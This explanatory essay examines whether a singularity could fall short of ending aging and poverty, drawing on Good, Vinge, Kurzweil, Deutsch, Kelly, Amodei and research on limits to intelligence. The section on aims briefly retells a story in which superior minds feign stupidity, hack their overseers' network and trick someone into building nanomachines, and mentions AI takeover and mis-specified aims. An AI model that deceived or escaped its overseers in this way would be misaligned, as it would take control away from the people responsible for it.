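# Could a technological singularity stop short of ending aging and other major human problems?

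## What a singularity, an end to aging and post-scarcity would each mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself and other technology so fast that human life changes beyond reliable prediction. Many people who expect one also expect it to end disease, aging and poverty, but these are separate predictions. Machines might come to think far better than people while people still age at roughly the present rate and some still go hungry. How likely that is depends partly on biology and on how long experiments take, and a good deal on who controls the machines and who can afford what they produce.

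The question became somewhat more urgent on 21 November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported on 23 November that the proof was still under scrutiny. By 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, which normally means that a computer program has checked the logic step by step.

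Heads of AI companies made claims about medicine in the same month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics in less than a decade, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*. The article also quoted the executive chairman of the drugmaker Vertex, who called such timelines "complete BS". OpenAI's president went further than Amodei and suggested that AI could make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

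Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that AI models are now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as quoted by Raj. Wang meant this as a sign that superhuman AI is close, but a drug developer could see the same needs as reasons why medicine advances slowly.

### Who built an end to aging into the singularity

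The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

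That definition doesn't mention medicine or wealth. Good thought the machine's value to the world would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain". It would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant. He said only that the machines might be able to solve the problems that microbes and people have created. He had been blunter a few years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, leading to either utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

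Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual word. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, and chose the name because he thought every existing model of human affairs would fail beyond it. He took human extinction seriously as a possible outcome, though it wasn't the one that frightened him most. He mentioned immortality only when asking what people would get if their most extravagant hopes came true. He also described a world in which computers grow very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up". He expected it to look like a golden age, with a glut of technical riches but no further progress. On his account, then, a singularity and material plenty could each occur without the other.

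The inventor Ray Kurzweil joined these ideas. In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He called this period "neither utopian nor dystopian", but in the same passage he listed death among the things it would transform. Elsewhere in the book he was more definite, saying that technology would reverse aging and illness, solve hunger and poverty, and make death a soluble problem.

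Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), changes the order of events. In it, the singularity is the merger of human brains with AI, around 2045, and both material abundance and the defeat of aging come earlier. Medicine has to defeat aging first, with the AI and tiny machines of the 2030s, although people often cite Kurzweil for the view that a singularity will cure it. He also wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity. That is reasonable, since unpredictability is the event's defining feature, but it means that the definition alone cannot guarantee an end to aging or to anything else, and anyone who predicts one needs a further argument.

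Mathematicians also use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth is proportional to a quantity's size, *x*. If growth is instead proportional to *x*², so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at the finite date *T*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, says that AI which speeds up AI research could in principle produce this hyperbolic growth. It adds that frictions in finite systems normally bend the curve into an S shape long before the infinite point, and that most people now use "singularity" for any very rapid takeoff of AI.

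### Superintelligence, transformative AI and post-scarcity

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every intellectual task. This is a higher bar than Good's, which only required the machine to beat any single person. Genewein and colleagues give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than these experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A program that is superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein structures does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues also caution that even AI far above the human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could "cure" ageing.

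Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, with or without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where AI gains no new abilities and today's abilities only get cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed job falls by three-quarters each year, which they consider a conservative reading of the trends, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then buy mathematical or programming work that only the largest companies can afford now. They call this cognitive industrialization. It could overturn the job market without producing any new treatments for aging.

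Post-scarcity is a condition in which everyone can get nearly all material goods at almost no cost. Kurzweil's proposed route is nanotechnology, the building of objects molecule by molecule, which he expects to make virtually any physical product cheap. But a factory that makes anything for pennies does not produce post-scarcity if its owner charges as much as buyers will pay, or if a blockade cuts off the people who need its products. The definition also leaves out non-material goods such as rank, which stays scarce however much factories produce because only one runner can finish first.

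### Slowing, halting and reversing aging

"Ending aging" can mean slowing, halting or reversing it, and each has a different effect on the mortality rate, the chance that a person of a given age dies within the year. In adults, this rate rises with age. A treatment that slows aging makes the rate rise more slowly, one that halts aging keeps it constant, and one that reverses aging lowers it to a youthful level.

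Suppose a woman starts treatment at 70. If it slows her aging, her risk at 90 will be higher than it was at 70 but lower than that of an untreated woman of 90. If it halts her aging, her risk at 90 or 110 will be the same as it was at 70, but she will also have a 70-year-old's heart and joints for as long as she lives. Only reversal would give her back the risk she had at 25. A treatment that halts aging is therefore worth much more to someone of 30 than to someone of 80, and a promise to "end aging" means little unless it is clear which of these goals is meant.

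Even fully reversing aging would not make people immortal, because accidents, violence and any infections that medicine could not yet control would still kill them. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone's annual mortality rate stayed at one in a thousand forever. The chance of surviving *n* more years would be 0.999 to the power *n*. Half the population would still be alive after about 690 years and some 37 percent after a thousand, but everyone would eventually die. Calling death a "choice" tends to obscure this distinction, which Kurzweil himself drew when he wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want, and added that this is subtly different from living forever.

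Curing diseases is a different goal from ending aging. A cure removes one cause of death, but the body goes on aging and becomes more vulnerable to the causes that remain. Medicine could cure every disease on Amodei's list without stopping anyone's aging. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. It describes the pace of medical progress, so a person could benefit from it while still aging between treatments.

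### The outcomes in between

The table sets out five outcomes between modest change and a world without these problems.

| Outcome | Disease and aging | Material life |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI spreads like earlier technologies | Medicine improves at about its usual pace | Growth is gradual and poverty shrinks slowly |
| 2. Transformative AI with ordinary lifespans | Care is better, but people age and die much as before | The economy changes as much as it did in the industrial revolution |
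| 3. Most diseases curable and aging slowed | People live longer and healthier lives that still end in old age | Anything from wide plenty to deep inequality |
| 4. Aging reversed but other problems left | Mortality stays at a youthful level; accidents and violence still kill | Poverty, war or exclusion persist |
| 5. Nearly all material and medical problems solved | Aging is optional and almost every disease has a cure that people can get | Post-scarcity |

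Outcome 1 is roughly what people mean when they call AI a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone. A singularity would rule out this outcome but is compatible with any of the other four. The table omits outcomes in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, because they are not cases of stopping short. Good and Vinge both thought such outcomes possible, and Kurzweil warned in 2024 that human survival is in question if people fail to meet the dangers of these technologies.

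The outcomes won't necessarily arrive in numbered order or reach everyone at once. A society could reverse aging for people who can pay and leave the rest at outcome 2. It could also feed and house everyone at almost no cost while medicine lagged, which is the order Kurzweil expects. Research fields will probably advance at different speeds too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. But it expects the greatest gains where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. On that view, the results of November 2026 are good evidence about mathematics and rather weak evidence about medicine. VentureBeat, whose examples came from mathematics and theoretical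 physics, judged that a threshold "has clearly been crossed" even though people still set the research agenda. That may be right for proofs, but it doesn't show which outcome in the table comes next.

### Four ways of stopping short

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, humanity either fails to align AI (make it pursue the aims people intend) and permanently loses control, or succeeds and uses AI to solve all its other problems. They reject this all-or-nothing picture. Aligned AI would end disease, aging or want only if a solution exists, someone directs the AI to work on it, it comes in time, and it reaches people.

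Some problems may be impossible to solve at any level of intelligence, because a superintelligence would still be subject to the laws of physics and to mathematical limits on what any computer can work out. Making everyone richer than average is logically impossible, but nobody has a comparable proof that an old body cannot be repaired.

A solution can also come too late for some people. Every research project contains some non-compressible time, which more intelligence cannot shorten, such as the time spent waiting for an animal to age. A treatment that arrives in 2090 may end aging for humanity, but it will do nothing for most people who are 50 in 2026.

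Whether a superintelligence would end aging also depends on its aims and on who controls it. Good claimed that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A superintelligence with aims of its own might not work on human aging. An obedient one might belong to people with other priorities, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers. Its owners might also just use it for whatever is profitable.

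Finally, a cure can exist without reaching the people who need it. The price may be too high, a regulator may refuse approval, the nearest clinic may be more than a day's travel away, or patients may not trust the people offering it. None of these obstacles is a gap in scientific knowledge, so further discoveries would not necessarily remove them.

Optimists can reasonably reply that superintelligence could help with more than discovery. It might design cheaper factories and better trials, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include more competent government among its possible benefits. The strength of this reply depends on whether the four conditions tend to hold together. If each had, say, an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 41 percent. If the same causes tended to bring about all four, the chance would be closer to 80 percent.

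## Arguments from principle: does superintelligence imply the power to solve these problems?

Written out in full, the inference from superintelligence to an end to aging has six steps. They are the four conditions above, plus the arrival of superintelligence and its ability to find a solution:

1. Superintelligence arrives.
2. Aging has a solution that the laws of physics permit.
3. The superintelligence can find that solution.
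4. It can find it soon.
5. It works on the problem, because its owners tell it to or because it has that aim itself.
6. The treatment reaches the people who need it.

If all six steps hold, aging ends. The same steps apply to cancer and hunger, but different ones are in doubt. Steps 2 and 3 are open questions for aging, but they already hold for hunger because we know that food ends it. The uncertainty about hunger lies in direction and delivery. Arguments from principle can test steps 2, 3 and 5, but they are much less useful for judging speed and delivery.

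### What the laws of physics permit

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the boldest case for step 2. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he claims that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can keep it from being technologically possible. He argues that a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure exists whether or not anyone ever finds it. He thinks aging is the same general type of problem, complicated by present-day standards but only finitely so.

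He argues for the principle by contradiction. If no law of nature forbade some change, yet no amount of knowledge could bring it about, that impossibility would itself be a regularity in nature. It would then be a law or follow from one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change after all. Every physical change is therefore either forbidden or achievable with the right knowledge. *Travelling at the speed of light*, a newsletter, quotes the passage in which he calls this a "momentous dichotomy".

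The principle can look like a tautology, since it says that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises that objection and answers that the principle's real claim is that there is no barrier to knowledge. That's a fair answer, but it moves the controversial part from step 2 to step 3. Someone can accept that a cure for aging is physically possible and still doubt that any mind will ever discover it.

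*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) gives "possible" a more exact meaning. A task is a set of starting states, each paired with the end states that would count as success. A constructor is anything that can cause such a change and remain able to cause it again, such as a factory or a chemical catalyst. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or on how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. The task's description must include the energy used and the waste produced, because otherwise a task could seem possible only because an impossible step was left out.

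On this definition, reversing aging means turning an old body, plus energy and raw materials, into a youthful body with the same mind, plus waste. Deutsch claims that every disease has a cure, and the only exception he makes is brain damage that has already destroyed the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. A treatment for dementia might give such a patient a healthy brain without restoring the memories.

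Deutsch also distinguishes two ways of explaining why a perpetual motion machine fails. An engineer might point out that one axle exerts too little torque, which leaves the inventor free to try another axle, or that the machine violates a conservation law, which rules out every design. The failures of anti-aging medicine so far are all of the first kind, since they rule out only particular treatments. The second law of thermodynamics, which people sometimes cite as ruling out every treatment, forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system. A body is not isolated, because it takes in food and gives off heat, so it can build new tissue, as children do for years.

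Another part of the theory, which Deutsch offers only as a conjecture, is that if several tasks are each possible, and each ends in a state from which the next can start, then the whole sequence is possible. So if aging consists of many kinds of damage and medicine could repair each one, it could repair them all, provided that each repair left the patient fit for the next. A patient too frail to survive the first treatment would not meet that condition.

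The principle doesn't provide a forecast. Deutsch's dichotomy applies to a change made in a given time with given resources, so rejuvenating a person might be possible in a century with enormous equipment and impossible in a week with the contents of a hospital. He also warns against treating "hard" as "unlikely", and he declines to give odds on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that no problem-free utopia is possible because people's values and objectives can go on improving.

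### Long-lived animals and newborn children

Biology offers more concrete evidence for step 2. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. Researchers counted 507 annual growth rings in the shell of one ocean quahog, a North Atlantic clam. Hydra, a tiny freshwater polyp, shows no clear rise in mortality with age in the laboratory. The whale is the most relevant example because it is a mammal, with much the same cell chemistry as humans. Even if statisticians establish a maximum human lifespan, that limit doesn't apply to all mammals.

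Reproduction also shows that old cells can give rise to young animals. A 35-year-old woman's egg comes from a cell that formed before she was born, yet her baby is born young. Cloning shows that this reset doesn't depend on eggs and sperm having stayed young. Dolly the sheep grew from an egg given the nucleus of a six-year-old ewe's udder cell, and something in the egg made the genes of that old, specialised cell direct the development of a lamb.

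These examples show that long life and cellular rejuvenation are physically possible, but they show much less about what is possible in an adult human body. A bowhead's genes shape the animal from the embryo onward. Even if a doctor could get a few of those genes into every cell of a 70-year-old woman, they would not rebuild arteries and joints that had formed without them. Hydra stays young by constantly replacing its cells, but it has no brain to preserve. Most of the neurons in a person's cerebral cortex have to last a lifetime, and replacing them all might destroy the memories and personality that the treatment was meant to save.

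The reset between generations has the same drawback in a stronger form. It works on one cell, which then loses its old role and develops into a new individual. The baby gets none of its mother's memories. Reproduction can also succeed even though many fertilised eggs never become babies, whereas a patient has only one body to risk. Partial reprogramming aims to get some of the benefit without the loss of cell type. Experiments will have to show whether it can work throughout a living person.

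Aging may be a fairly narrow target. In Futures Podcast's *Biological Immortality w/ Dr. Andrew Steele*, Steele points out that cancer, heart disease, stroke, dementia and grey hair all become common at around the same time of life. He infers that some shared processes must drive them. That's plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Natural selection only weakly favors a heart that could last 200 years in an animal whose kidneys last 80, so separate kinds of damage could arrive together without a common cause. A superintelligence would then have to make many separate repairs.

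### Six limits on any intelligence

Step 3 requires that if a solution exists, the superintelligence can find it. A Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues lists six kinds of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

The first limit is fundamental physics. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information uses energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one watt could in principle power more than 300 billion billion erasures a second. This limit is so loose that it is unlikely to be what keeps people from living longer.

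Real time is a tighter constraint. If nobody can simulate a process accurately enough, experimenters have to wait for it to happen. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and the weather as examples. Having to wait is why some of the time needed for aging research can't be compressed.

There are also limits on manipulating matter. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't exist within a finite space or with finite energy, and building the others takes time and resources. Kurzweil, for example, expects tiny machines to repair the body, but an adult body contains roughly 30 trillion cells. A system that repaired a million cells every second would need almost a year to visit each one once, and the patient would go on aging meanwhile. A thousand such systems would finish in about eight hours, if the body could supply the energy and get rid of the heat.

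The fourth limit is ignorance. Every measurement has finite precision, and some facts never show up in the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which do not shrink as a sample grows. Its examples include the answers of people who don't respond to surveys and the outcome a patient would have had under a different treatment.

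Suppose that in a trial, 60 percent of treated patients recover and 50 percent of untreated patients do. The treatment may have helped 10 percent of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50 percent and harmed 40 percent. The trial can't distinguish these cases because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial a hundred times larger with the same recovery rates wouldn't narrow the range. A superintelligence could narrow it only by getting a different kind of data, perhaps by finding a gene that predicts who will benefit.

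Complexity theory concerns problems for which the computation required may grow explosively with the problem's size. For example, computer scientists have proved that even simplified versions of protein folding belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Nevertheless, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, predicts the shapes of many real proteins. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough.

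The last limit is a logical one, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit. But a doctor needs only a treatment that works on human beings, not a method that answers every possible question, and nobody has shown that this limit prevents finding such a treatment.

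Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure aging. The limits medicine is most likely to meet are real time, manipulation and ignorance, and they mostly make a cure slower or more expensive to find. No one has identified any of them as the reason people must die at 120.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that believers in a singularity confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, he imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He calls the opposite expectation thinkism, the belief that someone can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough.

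Aging is one of his main examples. He argues that no mind could work out how the body functions by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary experiments haven't been done yet. Cells have slow metabolisms, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. He likewise argues that particle physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

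One reply is that the AI could experiment on a simulated body. Kelly rejects this in a later essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that a model of every molecule in the body would run slower than the body. That may be true, but a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Weather forecasters ignore nearly every molecule in the atmosphere and can still predict the weather several days ahead. The hard part is learning which details are safe to ignore, and for a human body that would itself take many experiments.

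Kelly argues against the idea of an instant cure, but he concedes that AI will significantly speed up discovery and will ask questions no person would ask. His argument is therefore weaker than it first looks, because someone who expects a superintelligence to end aging in 30 years can agree with nearly all of it.

Protein folding is also partial evidence against his view. He mocks a scenario in which an AI solves a version of that problem in a few hours. AI has since become extremely good at predicting protein structures, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Mindplex's *Solving aging* (2024) stresses that AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of experimentally determined structures that scientists had been building since 1971. David Baker, who shared the prize, said that databases of that quality are rare.

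AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, could learn without such data because the rules of Go determine who has won, so every game it played against itself produced a reliable result. According to Mindplex, its predecessor had studied around 160,000 games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero studied none, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then beat the predecessor in all 100 of their games. Nobody can write down the rules of a human body in that way. Some facts about bodies, such as which gene sits on which chromosome, are accidents of history that scientists can learn only by observation.

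Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, makes the related objection that medicine offers AI less suitable training data and slower feedback than writing does. Language models learned to write from billions of examples of real writing, and papers about writing would have been a poor substitute. Medicine has plenty of papers about bodies but nothing like billions of records describing bodies in molecular detail, and privacy laws make such records difficult to collect. A user can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds, whereas the benefits and side effects of a drug against aging might take decades to appear.

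Miller is right that the data don't exist. His comparison applies best to AI that learns as present language models do, from enormous numbers of examples. Human biologists have learned a great deal from far fewer, and a superintelligence would presumably need fewer still. It could also collect the missing data. Dario Amodei, in an essay that Mindplex quotes, asks readers to think of AI as "a virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new measurement methods.

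Amodei's position is closer to Kelly's than their tones suggest. He accepts that intelligence doesn't help when raw data are missing, and he too uses the example of particle physics, where physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. He thinks superintelligence might not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Both men therefore expect AI to need experiments, but they disagree about how much faster it could do them.

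*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers what would remain scarce if machines did almost all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Hypotheses and analyses would be easy to produce, but it would still be difficult to decide which ideas deserve a test, get access to instruments and specimens, and establish what the results support.

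DeBardeleben grants the objection that a superintelligence would also be better at choosing and checking, but replies that no model has access to a measurement nobody has made. Better reasoning can make each experiment more informative, but it can't supply the result in advance. As a small example of an AI system thinking without new evidence, he cites Pal and colleagues, who let a system extend a network of concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still adding concepts and finding links among them, but the new concepts no longer took it farther from where it had started. A result from one such system is little evidence about a superintelligence, though it suggests that more thinking isn't always the best use of a computer.

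DeBardeleben contrasts this with mathematics, which needs no physical experiments. He cites a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy various constraints on their connections. By 7 October 2026, its log listed 192 new records for that year, spread over 80 of the table's 126 entries. He cautions that earlier records are incomplete and that the log doesn't prove AI caused the surge. Still, nobody can check a proposed treatment for aging at once, the way a computer can check a proposed network.

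Automated laboratories narrow the gap. In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI proposes an experiment, controls the instruments, studies the result and chooses what to measure next. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise specimens and procedures. Cells in dishes are much easier to standardise than people in their eighties, who differ in their genes, their past illnesses and the other drugs they take.

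Present systems are also some way from working alone. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that they are useful as "co-scientists", while people still do at least one major part of the job, such as choosing the problem or running the physical experiment. This is evidence about the AI of 2026 and doesn't establish a limit on superintelligence, which by definition would be far more capable.

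### How few experiments would be enough?

A superintelligence might also need far fewer experiments than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in which humanity has an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a coded pattern, one bit per second, and people receive about four million bits over roughly a month and a half. Further messages arrive every ten years. By studying the messages intensely, people work out much of the physics of the universe they come from.

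Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, as one hypothesis worth considering, by the third frame. He agrees that there is a limit to what one can learn from a given amount of data, but says that people who raise this point assume without argument that the limit is close to human performance.

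On average, one bit of evidence can remove at most half of the remaining probability. Forty ideal yes-or-no results could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) equally likely ones. Biologists already have vastly more than 40 bits of data about aging. If the amount of data were the only constraint, they might already have enough to find the answer.

But an ideal result has to split the remaining hypotheses evenly and without error, and most data don't. *That Alien Message* acknowledges that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A computational physicist who writes as titotal based a rebuttal on this point in 2023. Two apples attract each other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. No webcam could detect the attraction, and a video of two apples falling side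 by side would seem to show that they don't attract each other.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the eighteenth century, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that a superintelligence could have discovered the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, but not without them. The pictures of an apple and of grass that titotal asks readers to study are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

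Blood from old people differs from blood from young people in thousands of ways. Some of these differences may cause decline, while others may result from it or even be part of the body's defence against it. A superintelligence could probably rule out many explanations that human researchers still take seriously, but choosing among the rest would usually require changing one thing and seeing what happened.

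The theory of ideal intelligence also suggests that the best possible thinker would still do experiments. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and updates its beliefs perfectly as evidence comes in. No real computer could run it. No other agent does better on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. Yet when AIXI is uncertain, it takes actions partly to see what they reveal, and it stops exploring when further information is no longer worthwhile.

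Yudkowsky is probably right that people waste most of their evidence, and titotal is right that some questions need evidence nobody has collected. Which point matters more for aging depends on how much can be learned from existing data, which neither argument measures. Step 3 therefore looks plausible given enough time, but an instant answer looks unlikely. If progress requires watching people grow old, better reasoning may reduce the number of studies needed much more than the length of each one.

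### Why ability doesn't supply the aim

Step 5 is about what the superintelligence does with its ability. Being good at reaching goals doesn't imply having any particular goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily see disease as bad and work to end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final aim.

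Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure of intelligence that illustrates the separation between intelligence and goals. It scores an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks, each with a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens. One rule might give points for every healthy person, and another for every paperclip. A very intelligent agent would do well under either, so we can't infer from its score which rule a company will build into it.

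The same framework doesn't specify how much weight an agent gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones. For tasks without a fixed end, someone has to choose that weight, and Genewein and colleagues note that no single choice is optimal. An AI that optimized only for the next quarter's results might be very good at selling existing drugs but never start a 40-year study of aging.

In *That Alien Message*, humans stand for the AI and receive messages from senders who turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans pursue their own plans rather than the senders' welfare. They pretend to be stupid, break into the senders' computer network and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines. A story isn't evidence of what an AI would do, but this one shows that it's possible to understand someone perfectly and have no wish to help them.

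One decent reply is that morality may contain truths that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover. Deutsch believes that moral progress is objective and that better explanations lead to better values as well as better machines. Even so, an AI could know that something is good without being moved to do it, as often happens with people. A morally serious AI might also decide that something else, such as preventing a war or reducing animal suffering, was more urgent than extending human lives.

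The other, more practical reply is that companies train an AI to do what customers want rather than picking its aims at random, and very few things are in greater demand than health. So somebody would quite likely have an obedient superintelligence work on cancer and aging. But this is a prediction about training methods and markets, and it doesn't follow from the concept of superintelligence. Training might produce an AI whose real aims differ from the intended ones.

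Even an AI with the goal of curing aging would need permission to try. DeBardeleben argues that authority has to come from institutions, and that giving an AI control of an experiment does not transfer responsibility for what goes wrong. For a trial on people, a regulator or hospital would have to decide what risks are acceptable, and volunteers would have to agree to take them. Any of them could refuse, even if a superintelligence advised them very well.

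## Models of how much faster medical research could go

Even if a superintelligence can find a treatment for aging, works on it, and has every permission it needs, whether that takes ten years or sixty will matter to someone who is 50 today. Several authors have estimated how fast AI-driven research could go. Their methods range from an informed guess to a growth model. None is a measurement, but they state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to see which ones matter.

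### Marginal returns to intelligence

The best-known estimate comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and give people instructions. Amodei asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists, but leaves open when that period begins.

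He thinks the truth lies somewhere between two extremes and differs from field to field. He rejects the idea that the AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the idea that data and social institutions already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little.

To find it, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots (the benefit of adding one more) is small. He wants people to consider the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, how soon it helps, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

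He names five things that might run short:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals live at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Data.** In biology he thinks the shortage is mostly one of quality. His own research on proteins produced huge amounts of data, but the data were noisy and didn't show which types of cell the proteins had come from.
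- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.
- **Human cooperation.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all slow things down, and an aligned AI would not simply override them.
- **Room within the laws of physics.** A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

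Most of these overlap with the limits that Genewein and colleagues list. Amodei adds that many of them weaken over time. An AI that has to wait for the results of mouse experiments might use that time to invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or to help design a better system of trials. He therefore expects the other factors to greatly limit what intelligence can achieve at first and to limit it less later on, although the limits set by the laws of physics will remain.

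### From one discovery a year to a century in a decade

Amodei bases his estimate for biology on his view that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

He then argues that a shortage of talent limits how often these discoveries happen. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects are also often small and have few believers, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. And most of the discoveries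 don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

From this he guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

A tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries would speed up progress tenfold only if the rest of biology kept up. If major discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. Amodei says that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. That may be true, but it can follow slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and a regulator first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. If that lag stayed at 11 years, a tool invented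 in the first year of the compressed century would produce its first medicine after the decade was over. Amodei argues that the AI would speed up the whole research process, including the development of treatments. His estimate therefore depends on the lag at least as much as on the number of discoveries.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of at least 100 years per year. These views are consistent if research faces a minimum delay rather than a maximum rate of progress. Suppose a century of biology requires five rounds of experiments, each taking a year and depending on the results of the previous round. That century of progress would take at least five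 years, but laboratories could study thousands of problems in parallel during that time. More copies of the AI would increase the number of problems studied without shortening any round.

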